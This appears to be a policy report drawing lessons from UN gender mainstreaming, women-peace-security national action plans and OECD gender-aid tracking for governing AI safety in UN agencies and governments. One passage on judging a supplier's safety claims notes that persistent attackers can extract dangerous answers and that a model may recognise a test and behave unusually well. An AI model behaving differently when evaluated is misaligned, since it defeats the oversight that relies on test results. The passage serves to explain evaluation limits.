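Even where an entity has a gender unit, the unit's staff may not be able to concentrate on gender. UN Women reports that 29 entities had widened their units' work to other subjects, including disability, racism, the environment and mental health. This may make sense where the subjects overlap, but it gives the same few people more to cover. Only 16 entities had dedicated funds for bringing their gender focal points together. A manager could cheaply add AI safety to the work of an existing ethics or data-protection unit, but the staff might then treat it as one more of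 their many duties.

ITU and UNESCO, the two agencies that lead the UN's coordination on AI, have not been exemplary in adopting the UN's gender arrangements. Neither is among the 46 entities that UN Women lists as having had a specific senior-level mechanism for gender accountability in 2024.

### Staff and gender mainstreaming at the World Bank

Counting units does not show whether anyone designs projects differently. *Bureaucratic Representation and Gender Mainstreaming in International Organizations* (Heinzel, Weaver and Jorgensen, 2024) examines this at the World Bank, where staff have considerable freedom in designing projects. It uses the Bank's own index, which gives a project one point each for analysing gender issues, planning action on them and including them in its monitoring. Nearly half of the projects approved between 2009 and 2017 scored less than the full three points, although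 the Bank wanted full mainstreaming in all of them.

The researchers linked 2,076 projects to the staff in charge and asked whether projects run by women scored higher. They controlled for country, sector, year, and each project's size and gender focus. Managers might still assign women to projects that already emphasise gender, or women might apply for them. To account for this, the researchers used the number of team leaders on a project as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a woman leads the project but should not otherwise affect its score. Each additional leader raised the chance that at least one was a woman by about 15 per cent.

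Women and men were equally likely to include some gender component. But projects with a woman among the leaders scored 0.38 points higher on the index, about 19 per cent for an average project. Without the instrument, the difference was 0.11 points, or roughly 5 per cent. The larger estimate is right only if extra leaders do not improve the gender work directly, for example by having more time for it. The researchers argue that their controls make a direct effect unlikely, but a cautious reader might trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

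The results for managers are more useful for assigning responsibility. Projects scored higher when the country director was a woman, but the researchers found no such difference for practice managers, who supervise staff within a sector. Country directors have a formal duty to see that projects consider gender, and practice managers do not. Heinzel and colleagues infer that women make a difference when they have both the mandate and the discretion to act. Experience also mattered in an exploratory test, where men who had run more gender-focused projects did somewhat deeper work than women who had not.

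The researchers also surveyed team leaders, asking them to rate invented projects on their chances of approval and likely effect on development. Some of the projects had separate targets for women and men. Team leaders of both sexes thought the targets would help a project win approval. On a ten-point scale, women rated the development impact of projects with targets 0.61 points higher than men did. However, they also rated projects without targets 0.44 points higher than men did, though this difference was not statistically significant. The survey is therefore weak evidence that women valued the targets themselves more. Only 178 people replied, or 7.6 per cent of those the invitation reached.

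The index measures what staff wrote into projects, so the study doesn't show whether women in the borrowing countries benefited. The researchers expect similar results at other development agencies, where staff also have discretion and need approval for their projects. They doubt the same holds for security organisations or for bodies whose member states control most decisions. So the findings may apply to an agency that buys or funds AI, but much less to the Global Dialogue.

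Women support gender equality more than men do on average, but no obvious group stands out in the same way for AI safety, so drafters couldn't expect a change in recruitment to bring in staff who already care about it. A formal duty, combined with freedom to act on it and earlier experience of the work, might carry over. At the Bank, rules that applied to everyone got some gender content into most projects, but its depth varied with who was in charge.

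### The authority of the AI working group

The UN's existing coordinator for AI, the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, has less authority than UN Women. The UN Chief Executives Board's programme committee created it in October 2020 for a limited time. According to the Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, the group's tasks were to exchange information, build expertise inside the UN, support existing work and help agencies cooperate on training for governments. None of these tasks involves approving or stopping an agency's AI project.

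In October 2025 the committee thanked the working group and ended its mandate under the committee, but the group carried on. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) describes it as a "stable institutional coordination mechanism" for which ITU and UNESCO jointly provide the secretariat. The group grew from over 40 member entities in 2024 to over 60 by March 2026, though its web page still gives the figure as over 50. ITU's report does not give the number of people who work in the secretariat.

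The change may have made the group more permanent, but it also removed the group's formal link to the Chief Executives Board. If the Board issued a system-wide instruction on safety, it would have to decide who should report back on whether agencies had complied.

According to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office lead a second coordinating body, an AI subgroup that follows up on the Global Digital Compact. The subgroup and the working group now hold regular joint meetings. This is sensible, but an agency with a safety concern might still not know which of them should handle it.

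The UN handled its own use of AI separately. A task force under the Board's management committee drafted a model policy on responsible AI use in 2024. According to FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations, the task force's three co-chairs were senior managers from the refugee agency, the agricultural development fund and the UN Secretariat, and the aim was a text that organisations could use "to concretely guide their internal use of AI".

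The policy is a model, so it does not bind an agency until the agency adopts its own version. The working group's white paper, *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (UN Chief Executives Board, 2024), recommends that UN entities introduce or update internal AI policies, building on the task force's work. Like the ethical principles of 2022, the model covers only the AI that UN organisations use themselves, so an agency could adopt it in full and still fund an unsafe system for a health ministry.

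### Who can judge a safety claim

Suppose a supplier says its chatbot refused dangerous requests in 99 per cent of tests. A focal point with a few days' training could ask which version the supplier tested, in which languages, and who chose the requests. Some suppliers will answer badly enough to show that the figure is unreliable.

Judging a plausible answer is much harder. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal will do better. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved unusually well, a problem the Scientific Panel found to be growing. A focal point could not detect that from a supplier's report, nor could most gender or procurement specialists.

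Focal points would therefore need experts to turn to. The white paper urges the UN to develop "in-house granular and comprehensive AI expertise". The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024) argues for pooling this expertise, because separate agencies risk duplicating one another's work. It also includes risk criteria from the World Intellectual Property Organization for assessing commercial AI products. Focal points could use similar criteria to separate routine cases from those that need an expert.

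The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *World Bank Group Gender Strategy Mid-Term Review* favours a similar division of labour for gender, in which country teams lead the work and central gender groups and designated staff supply expertise. For AI, the agency running the project would make the decision, and a shared team would provide the technical judgement. To keep ownership clear, the head of the agency could be required to respond to the team's findings in writing before going ahead. Otherwise, managers might assume that because the team exists, someone else has dealt with safety.

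ITU would be an obvious host for the team, since it has technical staff and helps to run the working group. In 2025 it reviewed over 100 of its own AI activities, using risk level as one of the criteria, and identified over 40 staff involved in its AI for Good programme. But ITU also promotes the use of AI and has asked its member states for more money to do so. Its reviewers could face pressure to approve the kinds of projects their colleagues recommend. UNESCO has a different weakness, because it will lose the United States, the government with the closest ties to the leading developers. One solution would be for ITU to provide the offices and contracts while the team's head reported to the Chief Executives Board.

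### Staffing a large agency and a small one

ITU reports that 53 UN entities listed 729 AI projects for 2024, or about 14 each. If we assume that one project in ten needs expert review each year, that a review takes 15 working days and that a specialist works 220 days a year, the whole UN system would need roughly five specialists. The average entity would need only about 21 days of specialist time a year, so a full-time specialist there would have nothing to review for about nine-tenths of the year.

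The assumptions could easily be wrong. Some of the 729 projects are courses or research papers that need no review, and the list may leave out software that agencies buy for their offices. If half of the projects needed review, the system would require about 25 specialists. Even then, a shared team would suit most entities better than separate experts, because few people are experts in all of cybersecurity, biological risk and errors in welfare systems.

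A large agency that buys or funds dozens of AI systems would still need a small unit of its own. The unit's staff would already know how the agency works in an emergency and which failures its recipients could not survive, while outside reviewers would have to learn this each time. Judging by the gender figures, the unit's head should be appointed at P-5 or above and have a seat in the meetings where managers approve large projects. The unit should not belong to the department that promotes AI within the agency. Focal points in the main departments could handle routine checks if their job descriptions set aside time for them. For severe risks, the unit would call on the shared team.

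A small training institute with two AI projects does not need a safety unit or a special committee. None of the six training and research institutes in the gender survey had a senior committee or equivalent, but in four of them the head of the gender unit, or an equivalent, joined senior meetings. The institute could name one focal point, reserve perhaps a day a week for the work, and put safety on the agenda of its regular management meeting. The focal point would also need the right to call in the shared team without a manager's permission, since in a small office the manager may be the one who wants the project.

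## Getting governments to adopt national plans

A focal point in an international agency can question the AI systems the agency buys or funds, but has no say over what a government installs in its own hospitals or police stations. The UN faced the same limit on women, peace and security (WPS). The Security Council could pass resolutions, but only governments could change how they recruited soldiers or chose negotiators. In October 2004, four years after resolution 1325, the Council's president praised states that were writing national action plans and encouraged them to keep carrying out the resolution at home (Asante and Shepherd, *WPS at 25*, 2025).

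By the end of 2025, 116 countries and territories had adopted a national plan, according to UN Women's *National Action Plans*. The UN had asked governments to write these plans, so anyone who wants every state to write one for AI safety can look at what happened. Researchers know a good deal about what the plans contain, but much less about what they changed.

### From first draft to renewal

Sri Lanka's first national plan shows how governments typically produce them. In 2019 the women's ministry held consultations in all nine provinces with local officials, religious leaders and women who had lived through conflict. Donors and UN agencies reviewed a draft in 2021. The cabinet approved the plan in February 2023, and the government launched it on 8 March. The five-year plan, which runs until 2027, took about four years to prepare.

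The pandemic probably caused some of that delay, but even half of it would be too long for a safety plan. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete would double about 13 times in four years.

Early in the process, the government chooses a ministry to lead. *Twenty Years of Women, Peace and Security National Action Plans* (Hamilton, Naam and Shepherd, 2020) examined 128 plans that 81 states had published by August 2019. In Europe and the Americas, the foreign ministry usually led or several ministries shared the work. Most of the plans led by a ministry for women or gender came from Africa, the Middle East and Oceania.

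A foreign ministry in charge of a national plan tends to treat insecurity as something that happens in other countries, while a gender ministry often lacks the money and status to influence the army. An AI safety plan would probably go to a digital or economy ministry, which may know the technology well but usually has the job of promoting it.

Governments often set up two committees to connect the ministries. Deputy ministers or heads of department settle priorities on one, and more junior staff coordinate the daily work on the other. Norway's government said in its fourth plan that "no single body, section or embassy" could deliver all of it. The Netherlands went further in 2016 by sharing leadership of its third plan with a network representing more than 50 civil society organisations and research institutes.

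Once a plan is running, ministries are supposed to report on it regularly, and many governments hire outside evaluators. Norway's current plan, adopted in 2023, runs until 2030. In its tender for *Procurement of consultancy services to carry out a mid-term evaluation of Norway's* plan, the Norwegian public agency Norec asks for recommendations that the government can use in the remaining years. An evaluation is much less useful if it arrives after officials have drafted the next plan.

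Many governments never write a second plan. *Implementing Women, Peace and Security* (George, Koppell and colleagues, 2025) counted 112 UN member states with plans in June 2025. Only 50 had written more than one, and about 30 per cent of plans had expired in 2022 or earlier. UN Women's list still includes Afghanistan, whose plan formally ran until 2022 although the Taliban had taken power in 2021. The total of 116 therefore includes every government that has ever adopted a plan, and considerably fewer are now carrying one out.

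### Why governments adopted plans

Denmark adopted the first national plan in 2005. The number of countries with plans reached 55 in 2015, 82 in August 2019 and 100 by mid-2022. The Security Council could not compel countries to adopt plans, so something else must explain the spread.

Governments adopt national plans partly in imitation of others. The Strategist's *Taking stock of the WPS agenda* summarises a study of which states had adopted plans by 2015. States were more likely to have one if they belonged to a regional organisation with its own plan, and adoptions rose around the anniversaries of resolution 1325, when governments wanted something to announce. Later events fit the same pattern. ASEAN adopted a regional plan in 2022, and its members Viet Nam, Malaysia and Thailand all began their first national plans in 2024 or 2025. The European Union's action plan goes further and requires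 member states to implement national ones.

The study also found that democracies were more likely to adopt plans, as were states that had accepted without reservations the UN convention on discrimination against women. The Strategist takes the first result as a sign that women can campaign more effectively in democracies. That is plausible, but a democratic government might also adopt a plan because its ministers already agree with it. Rich and poor countries adopted plans equally often, and so did countries with and without recent conflicts.

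Donors mostly promoted national plans by offering help. Japan paid for UN Women's technical support in Sri Lanka. Japan and Australia supported its work in Bangladesh, as Sweden and Australia did in Timor-Leste. In Bangladesh, consultations supported by UN Women produced more than 150 recommendations. The consultations gave local women's groups a way to influence the plan's text, but they do not show that the groups had persuaded the government to write a plan.

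Helping another government write a national plan can be cheap. From 2019 to 2021 the British embassy in Uruguay spent about £10,000 on workshops where officials heard how other countries had written their plans on women, peace and security. According to Gender Associations' *Final evaluation of UK National Action Plan women peace security 2018 2022*, British diplomats also persuaded the government to involve civil society and to look beyond peacekeeping. Uruguay finished its plan in June 2022.

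A campaign for AI safety plans could use the same methods. The yearly Global Dialogue would give governments a deadline for announcements, regional organisations could set an example, and a few donors could pay for the drafting. Workshops for 100 governments would cost about £1 million at the price of Uruguay's. But because a plan costs a government so little to produce, adopting one is weak evidence that the government intends to do anything expensive.

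### What governments wrote in the plans

Hamilton and colleagues scored each plan from zero to five on how fully it set out monitoring and evaluation. Most plans scored three or more, and the average improved over time. However, a plan that scores three identifies the government's activities broadly and the responsible bodies "somewhat". Its only deadline is the end of the plan, so a ministry can do nothing for four years without missing a deadline.

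Some governments were far more specific. In its 2012–2016 plan, Burundi broke each objective into activities, named the responsible ministry and scheduled each activity to the nearest quarter. For example, it planned to create a pool of educators on conflict management and women's political participation in the second quarter of 2012. But it set indicators such as the "number of training sessions organised" without saying how many sessions would be enough. Ukraine did set numerical targets in 2016. Under the heading of violence against women, it planned 268 campaigns by 2020, with a separate target for each year.

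An outsider could easily check whether Ukraine ran its 268 campaigns, but the government could have met that target without reducing violence. Precise targets can also become outdated. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine had to revise its next plan to cover sexual violence in the war, human trafficking and civilian deaths.

A government can assign a duty to the right ministry without defining it precisely. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armies and police forces, reports that more governments now make defence and interior ministries responsible for women's participation. But many of the targets they give these ministries are vague and weakly monitored.

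Governments often mention new subjects in their plans before they commit to acting on them. George and colleagues looked at the plans of 13 countries that had joined an initiative by Finland and Spain to track progress. Eleven governments discussed extremism and nine discussed climate change, but they made comparatively few concrete recommendations on climate. Anyone counting how many governments "address" AI safety would need to distinguish mentions from commitments.

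The scores are limited because Hamilton and colleagues had to interpret very different documents, and they scored what governments wrote rather than what they did. They warn that even a plan with full marks is irrelevant if nobody implements it. Funding is the weakest part of most plans, and few governments explained in any detail how they would pay for theirs.

### Did the plans change anything?

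The governments most likely to adopt plans were democracies that had already accepted women's rights obligations. Many would probably have brought more women into diplomacy and the armed forces without a plan. Differences between countries with and without plans may therefore reflect how willing their governments already were to include women, rather than the effect of the plans.

Suppose that women's share of army officers rises from 10 to 16 per cent in countries that adopt plans, and from 10 to 14 per cent in similar countries that do not. If we look only at the countries with plans, the plans appear to add six percentage points. But the share rises by four points in similar countries without plans, so the estimated effect is only two points. Even that estimate may be too high, since a government may adopt a plan because it has already decided to recruit more women.

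A better test would compare early adopters with similar countries that adopted later, after checking that both groups had been changing at the same rate beforehand. Researchers could also look for an instrument like the one Heinzel and colleagues used at the World Bank. A regional organisation's plan pushes governments to adopt their own, but it may not be a valid instrument because it could also lead them to recruit more women even without a national plan.

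Evaluators of national plans have mostly relied on case studies. *Women, Peace, and Security*, an article evaluating the plans of Liberia, the Philippines, Norway and Iraq, combines case studies with an international index of women's status. It reports better policies in some places and significant progress where governments had political will, adequate funding and broad participation. But all four countries had plans, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without one. Political will could also explain both a well-run plan and the progress that followed it.

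*From Global Promise to National Action*, from the Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security, describes an earlier study with the same limitation. The researchers in that study asked what national plans had achieved in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Philippines, Serbia and Sierra Leone, all of which had a plan.

Women's share of the world's ambassadors and parliamentarians doubled over the 25 years after resolution 1325, according to the institute's *Monitoring Progress on the Women, Peace and Security Agenda*. But the share of peace agreements with provisions on gender fell from almost half in 2013 to about 30 per cent in 2023, while the number of countries with plans more than doubled. George and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the UN mediating fewer conflicts. The fall doesn't show that the plans failed, because they may have had good effects that the decline in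 UN mediation outweighed.

Colombia shows that a country can make progress on gender without a national plan. Hamilton and colleagues list it among the states that relied on their own equality laws instead, yet its 2016 peace agreement included provisions on gender. *Evaluation of Norwegian efforts for women, peace and security* (Fabra-Mata, Bell and colleagues, 2022) found that strong civil society organisations were critical to this. Norway had supported such groups before, during and after the signing. Colombian organisations also monitored whether their government was complying with resolution 1325.

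The same evaluation found no sign that being on the list of priority countries in Norway's plans had strengthened attention to gender in any peace process. Norway tended to list a country because Norwegian diplomats were already working on peace there, so greater Norwegian involvement in listed countries would not show that the list had an effect.

Fabra-Mata and colleagues credited Norway's plans with building knowledge and commitment inside its administration. They concluded that the plans had arguably worked better for political mobilisation than for managing aid. Norway had a set of indicators but did not use them systematically when making decisions.

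### Britain's plan for 2018–2022

The evaluation of Britain's fourth plan shows how hard it is to establish what a plan changed, even in a country with long experience of writing such plans. The foreign and defence ministries shared responsibility for the plan and reported to Parliament every year. They chose seven broad outcomes and nine focus countries, including Afghanistan, Libya and South Sudan, but did not prescribe activities because they wanted staff in each country to respond to local conditions.

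The foreign ministry hired Gender Associations, a Berlin consultancy, to evaluate the plan. Between March and June 2022 its team reviewed documents, interviewed 70 people and prepared case studies on the UN, Libya, Jordan and Mali. Many defence staff did not respond to interview requests, and the ministries dropped a planned staff survey because earlier ones had received few replies.

A larger obstacle was that, from the start of the plan, the government had recorded no baseline and had not applied a common monitoring framework. The evaluators could list activities, but could not show whether these had together changed the lives of women and girls, or separate the plan's contribution from other causes.

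They did find specific changes that British officials had helped to bring about:

- Uruguay and Jordan developed their own plans with British money, advice and diplomacy.
- In 2020 British diplomats led a group of ten states that abstained on a Russian draft resolution. The group feared the draft would weaken existing commitments on human rights.
- In the Democratic Republic of Congo, more than 300 victims of sexual violence and other abuses could safely take part in investigations and trials with British support.
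- At home, defence staff used the plan to press for stronger policies on sexual harassment. But the armed forces missed their target of 15 per cent women among new recruits in 2020.

The diplomatic result is the easiest to trace because the states' votes are on record. The evidence on Uruguay and Jordan is also good, but a member of the evaluation team had taken part in similar British work, including in Jordan, so readers may want to discount the evaluation's praise a little.

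Mali, which was not a focus country, provides an unplanned comparison. Embassy staff there told the evaluators they were unfamiliar with both the British and the Malian plan, but they had funded a project for survivors of violence and helped train women on the committee monitoring Mali's peace agreement, which was the kind of work the British plan called for. One British official said that, apart from funding, the main driver was the "personalities who lead (or not) at posts". If so, Britain would probably have achieved some of the listed results without a plan.

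The government could have kept the plan flexible and still made it measurable by having each embassy choose its own activities, record the situation at the start and set a target. Local staff would have lost very little freedom, and evaluators could have compared the results with the starting situation and the target.

### AI strategies and readiness assessments

Most governments that wanted to act on AI started with a national strategy. Canada published the first in 2017, and more than 70 other governments have followed. A typical strategy promises money for research, training for workers and wider use of AI in business and public services, often with a chapter on ethics. Its main purpose is to help the country benefit from AI, so a government can carry it out successfully without making any AI system safer.

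Some governments have included safety in their national AI plans. In its 2021 strategy, Britain said it took seriously the long-term risk of advanced AI whose goals differ from people's. This was unusual for a government at the time, but it created no duty that anyone could check. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was much more specific and gave named US agencies tasks with deadlines. The Commerce Department, for example, had 270 days to produce guidelines for developing safe AI systems. This precision made compliance easy to check, but it did not stop President Trump from revoking the order in January 2025.

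To find out how many strategies contain safety duties, deadlines and monitoring, researchers would need to score them line by line, as Hamilton and colleagues did with the gender plans. They should score duties separately from mentions of safety. Otherwise, Britain's 2021 sentence would count the same as a task assigned to a named agency with a deadline.

A government that volunteers for UNESCO's readiness assessment works with UNESCO and national experts to answer questions about its laws, society, economy, education and technical infrastructure, and receives a country report with recommendations. Dozens of countries have begun or finished an assessment. Chile, the first to complete one, later updated its national AI policy. But Chile had volunteered and was already interested in regulation, so the assessment may not fully explain the update.

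For a safety plan, the assessment could supply the baseline that the British gender plan lacked. It can show, for example, that a country has no data protection authority or very few specialists. But it does not test particular AI systems, and the government decides whether to act on its recommendations.

### What states without frontier developers could plan for

Companies in a handful of countries build the most capable AI models. A government elsewhere cannot inspect their laboratories, and a long plan about controlling frontier models would waste its officials' time. If 116 governments adopted safety plans but the United States and China did not, the total would look impressive, but the plans would not cover most frontier AI development.

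Still, a government without a frontier developer makes many decisions that affect safety. It buys AI systems for hospitals and welfare offices, regulates banks and power companies, and may oversee laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Its emergency services will have to respond if a system fails or someone uses one in an attack, wherever the developer is based. A short plan could require the government to:

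- list the public services that could not run safely if an AI system failed
- rehearse how to keep those services running without it
- name an office that receives reports of serious incidents and warns other countries
- arrange access to outside experts who can assess advanced models.

This would add something that most AI strategies lack, and the government could act on it without permission from any company. But it would do little to stop a developer from building a dangerous model. Countries that host developers would need plans that go further, for example by requiring independent testing before release and giving the government powers to intervene.

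Those host countries might prefer plans that focus on other countries. The British gender plan dealt almost entirely with other countries, and some people interviewed for its evaluation wanted Britain to apply the same principles at home. A government with a leading AI company could similarly fill its safety plan with training for poorer countries and leave out the company. The first question in a common template should therefore be what each host government requires of its own developers.

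There is also a case against asking for separate plans. A small ministry that already has a digital strategy, a cybersecurity strategy and a disaster plan may hire a consultant to write one more and then forget about it. Colombia's experience suggests that such a government could put the duties from a separate plan into existing laws or plans instead. Either way, the duties need to be specific, and somebody outside the ministry needs to be able to find them.

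### Making a plan checkable

Gender Associations lists six features of a strong plan: an inclusive drafting process, coordination, a defined role for civil society, funded monitoring, money for the activities and political will. These are sensible, but political will is hard to recognise in advance, and a government can have all six and still promise nothing definite. The table is narrower in scope and uses a hypothetical example to show how a government might turn a declaration about AI in hospitals into commitments that an outsider could check.

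| Feature | Declaration | Checkable commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Ministries will cooperate on safe AI | The health ministry's technology director answers for the work |
| Starting point | None | A public list of the 40 AI systems that hospitals rely on for urgent care |
| Result | Greater awareness of risks | Staff can treat urgent patients safely when any listed system is switched off |
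| Deadline | By the end of the plan | 20 systems by June 2028 and the rest by December |
| Evidence | The ministry will report on progress | The national auditor runs unannounced drills and publishes the results |
| Response to failure | None | The hospital suspends the system until it passes a drill |
| Renewal | Review when appropriate | Parliament debates the auditor's findings six months before the plan expires |

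No evidence could show that the government had broken the promises in the left-hand column, but by July 2028 a journalist could show that it had missed the first deadline in the right-hand column.

The government would still need to be able to change its plan, as Ukraine did after the invasion. If hospitals replaced half of the listed systems, the original target would make little sense. The ministry could be allowed to revise a target as long as it published the old one, the new one and its reason for the change. Without this requirement, it could lower every target shortly before the deadline and report complete success.

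## Paying for the mandate

Unannounced drills and public audits cost money. Agencies and governments have often promised to work on gender equality without calculating the cost, and those that did calculate it did not always find the funds.

### Budgets in UN agencies and national plans

In 2024, 63 per cent of the 75 entities on the UN's gender scorecard had a system for tracking their spending on gender equality, and 36 per cent met the financial benchmark they had set. According to UN Women, these were among the lowest results on the scorecard. An entity that doesn't track its spending can't tell whether it has met its benchmark, and many of those that tracked it found they had missed theirs.

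UN Women also asked the entities two new questions about money, and 67 answered. It asked whether the entity's gender policy had a costed plan, which states what the planned activities will cost, and whether the entity had disbursed adequate resources to carry out the policy.

| Type of entity | Costed plan: yes | Costed plan: no | Adequate money: yes | Adequate money: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds and programmes | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
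| UN Secretariat | 8 | 27 | 17 | 18 |
| Specialised | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Technical | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Training and research institutes | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 17 | 50 | 34 | 33 |

At least 17 entities therefore said they had spent enough without reporting a costed plan to compare their spending with. Some supported the claim with examples of expenses, such as travel to gender-related events. Some of the 50 entities that answered no thought "costed" meant that the money was already secured, so they may have had an estimate anyway. Others had no budget line for gender or were cutting staff.

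The UN had tried to solve this problem before. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reported that a task force was expected to ensure that every UN entity invested adequately in gender equality by July 2019. The task force was to recommend financing targets and consider how to increase resources "without leveraging additional resources", so it could offer little to an agency with no money to spare. In *25 Years After Beijing*, the head of UN Women at the time urged the UN to spend significantly more than the two per cent of development expenditure it had previously reported for gender equality.

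Governments have done little better in their national action plans. Our Secure Future's *Financing Women, Peace and Security* reviewed the plans of 101 countries and found that, by early 2023, 31 had estimated the cost of their activities. More than 50 mentioned the need for a budget but gave no figures. The reviewers could not tell whether the 31 governments had secured the money.

A cost estimate only shows how much money a government needs. Suppose a ministry calculates that its plan will cost $10 million, the finance ministry provides $2 million, and donors promise another $3 million. The government has secured only a fifth of the money, and half the plan will have no funding even if the donors keep their promises. The estimate is still useful because it lets a parliament see the gap.

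Adding the two samples together, to say that 48 of 168 bodies had costed plans, would give a meaningless total. The UN entities answered questions about their own internal policies in 2024, and they disagreed about what "costed" meant. The review of national plans covered documents that governments had written over 17 years, some of which had already expired.

### The independent review of 2023

Secretary-General Guterres commissioned an independent review of whether the UN had the staff, money and structure to deliver on gender equality. The consultancy Dalberg Advisors prepared it with two senior advisers, John Hendra and Kavita Ramdas (UN Women, 2024). Over nine months, the team consulted more than 300 people and examined more than 200 reports and evaluations.

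The United Nations' *Accompanying Note* (2023) summarises the review's findings in five points. The bluntest is that "mainstreaming has proven to be an ineffective approach". The others are a lack of shared understanding, inconsistent leadership, a patriarchal organisational culture and difficult relations with member states. The reviewers wanted every entity to plan and pay for work on equality as part of its main job, and to share the cost of coordination.

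The finding on mainstreaming is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reviewers were describing a strategy that most entities had never costed. They couldn't tell whether the idea was bad or just underfunded, so Hannan may still be right that mainstreaming lacked investment. But after a quarter of a century, chronic underfunding looks less like bad luck than a weakness of mandates that assign work to everyone without a budget for it.

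Critics also objected to how the UN ran the review. In an article republished by SES Eşitlik, Adalet, Kadın Platformu, Foteini Papagioti complained that the UN had not selected the consultants competitively and that the people most affected had few chances to contribute. But she accepted much of the review's diagnosis, including the finding that nobody could reliably assess the resources for gender equality across the UN system.

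### How the OECD gender marker works

Aid donors have a more developed way of tracking money. Since 1997 the OECD has had its own gender marker, and members of its Development Assistance Committee must code their aid projects with it. The committee consists of the main donor governments and the European Union. The OECD (2025) handbook and the OECD's data pages explain the procedure:

1. A project officer screens the project during its design. If nobody screens it, the officer leaves the code blank, and the OECD excludes the project from its percentages.
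2. The officer gives a score of 0 if the project has no gender equality objective. A literacy course that does nothing about the barriers girls face scores 0, even if half its pupils are girls.
3. A score of 1 ("significant") means that gender equality is a deliberate objective but not the main reason for the project.
4. A score of 2 ("principal") means that the donor would not have undertaken the project without its gender equality objective.
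5. The OECD adds up the full budgets of all projects that score 1 or 2, then divides the total by the budgets of all screened projects.

A project scores 1 only if its staff analyse how it would affect women and men, use the findings in its design, and avoid making inequality worse. The project also needs at least one explicit gender equality objective with an indicator to measure it. Staff must break data down by sex where applicable and commit to reporting the results.

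The fifth step has the largest effect on the totals. Norway is paying for a solar power programme in Guyana that includes training and apprenticeships for women. This component makes up 1 per cent of the budget, but the whole budget counts as aid with gender equality objectives because the programme meets the criteria. The OECD sets no minimum share for such components. It prefers a simple rule because more donors will then screen their projects, and it describes the results as an estimate.

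A donor might have three screened projects: a $50 million road that spends 1 per cent of its budget on jobs for women, a $40 million port with no gender objective, and $10 million of legal aid for women. The road scores 1, the port 0 and the legal aid 2. The donor reports that 60 per cent of its aid has gender equality objectives, although it spends only $10.5 million of its $100 million on gender equality. Both figures are correct, but a minister who quotes the first in a speech will probably mislead listeners.

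The marker also records commitments rather than payments. It does not cover donors' core contributions to international organisations, so it cannot show how much of governments' general funding for UN agencies goes to gender equality.

### The latest figures

Donors committed an average of $70.8 billion a year to projects with gender equality objectives in 2023 and 2024, or 48.2 per cent of the aid they could code, according to Focus 2030's *Which countries support gender equality in their Official Development Assistance?* (2024, updated March 2026). Only $6 billion of this, or 4.1 per cent of all the aid they could code, went to projects with gender equality as their main objective. Focus 2030's *Which G7 countries consider gender equality in their foreign aid?* (2018, updated March 2026) gives an average of $71.9 billion and 45.9 per cent for the same years. Because the two pages differ,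 "just under half" is safer than either decimal.

The two-year average hides a fall. The OECD's *ODA for gender equality is plummeting* (2026) reports that aid with gender equality objectives fell by 13 per cent from 2023 to 2024, more than the 8.3 per cent fall in donors' total aid. Aid for women's rights organisations fell by 28 per cent, from $799 million to $578 million. In 2025, total aid fell by another 23.1 per cent, the largest annual drop on record, according to the OECD (2026).

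Donors have made progress in some sectors. The share of energy aid with gender equality objectives rose from 4 per cent in 2014 to 49 per cent in 2024. But the Guyana programme is also an energy project, so the increase doesn't measure how much more money reached women.

### Audits of the codes

The most detailed independent check of the codes is *Are They Really Gender Equality Projects?* (Grabowski and Essick, 2020), a report for Oxfam. Grabowski and Essick examined 72 projects, worth a total of $6.28 billion, that seven large donors had presented as gender equality projects. They turned the OECD's minimum criteria into seven yes-or-no questions and searched each project's public documents for answers.

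Only two projects met all seven criteria, and another 11 met six. The average project met 3.8. While 72 per cent of projects had or mentioned a gender analysis, only 54 per cent had a gender-specific indicator. Just 21 per cent mentioned avoiding harm, even when the researchers counted related words such as "unintended".

Grabowski and Essick also found that 17 projects, almost a quarter, had the wrong code. Donors had marked 36 projects as principal, but gender equality was not the main objective of 14 of them. Donors had made the opposite mistake with three other projects.

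The sample is small, and the researchers deliberately chose large projects, so it can't give an error rate for all aid. They also used only public documents and visited no projects. Some donors may have done gender work that they did not publish, and France and Canada in particular made few documents available. But Britain published a great deal, and its projects still met only 70 per cent of the criteria on average.

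Britain's National Audit Office, which could ask for internal records, also found serious errors. The Department for International Development had estimated that £4.2 billion of its bilateral spending in 2018 went to programmes with a gender equality objective. Devex's *DFID faces wake-up call on gender equality strategy* reported that the auditors concluded the department had misclassified at least 33 per cent of this, or about £1.4 billion.

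Even an accurate code would not show whether a project worked. *International Assistance in Support of Gender Equality*, a 2023 report by Canada's auditor general, found that the foreign ministry could not show how about $3.5 billion a year in bilateral aid had improved outcomes for women and girls. The ministry gave auditors complete information for 50 of 60 projects, partial information for nine and no documents for one. Of the 26 indicators it had created to monitor its policy, 24 did not measure outcomes.

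### How a target can produce relabelling

A spending target gives managers a reason to change codes instead of projects. Suppose an agency has ten projects of $10 million each, and five score at least 1 on the OECD marker, so 50 per cent of its budget counts. The minister sets a target of 80 per cent, so the agency adds a $100,000 course for women to each of three other projects and writes the objective and indicator the OECD requires. The agency reaches 80 per cent but has moved only $300,000, or 0.3 per cent of its budget.

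This is the honest way to reach the target, and the courses may be worthwhile. A less careful agency could reach it by giving three unchanged projects a new code. Grabowski and Essick's findings suggest that few outsiders would notice.

Canada's experience shows why the choice of target matters. In 2017 it committed to spending 80 per cent of its bilateral aid on projects that integrated gender equality. It had already spent 86 per cent on such projects in the previous financial year, so the ministry could have met the target by doing less. Its second target was to spend 15 per cent on projects with gender equality as their main objective. The ministry never met it, but the share rose from 2 per cent before the policy to 14 per cent in 2019–20, then fell to 10 per cent in 2021–22.

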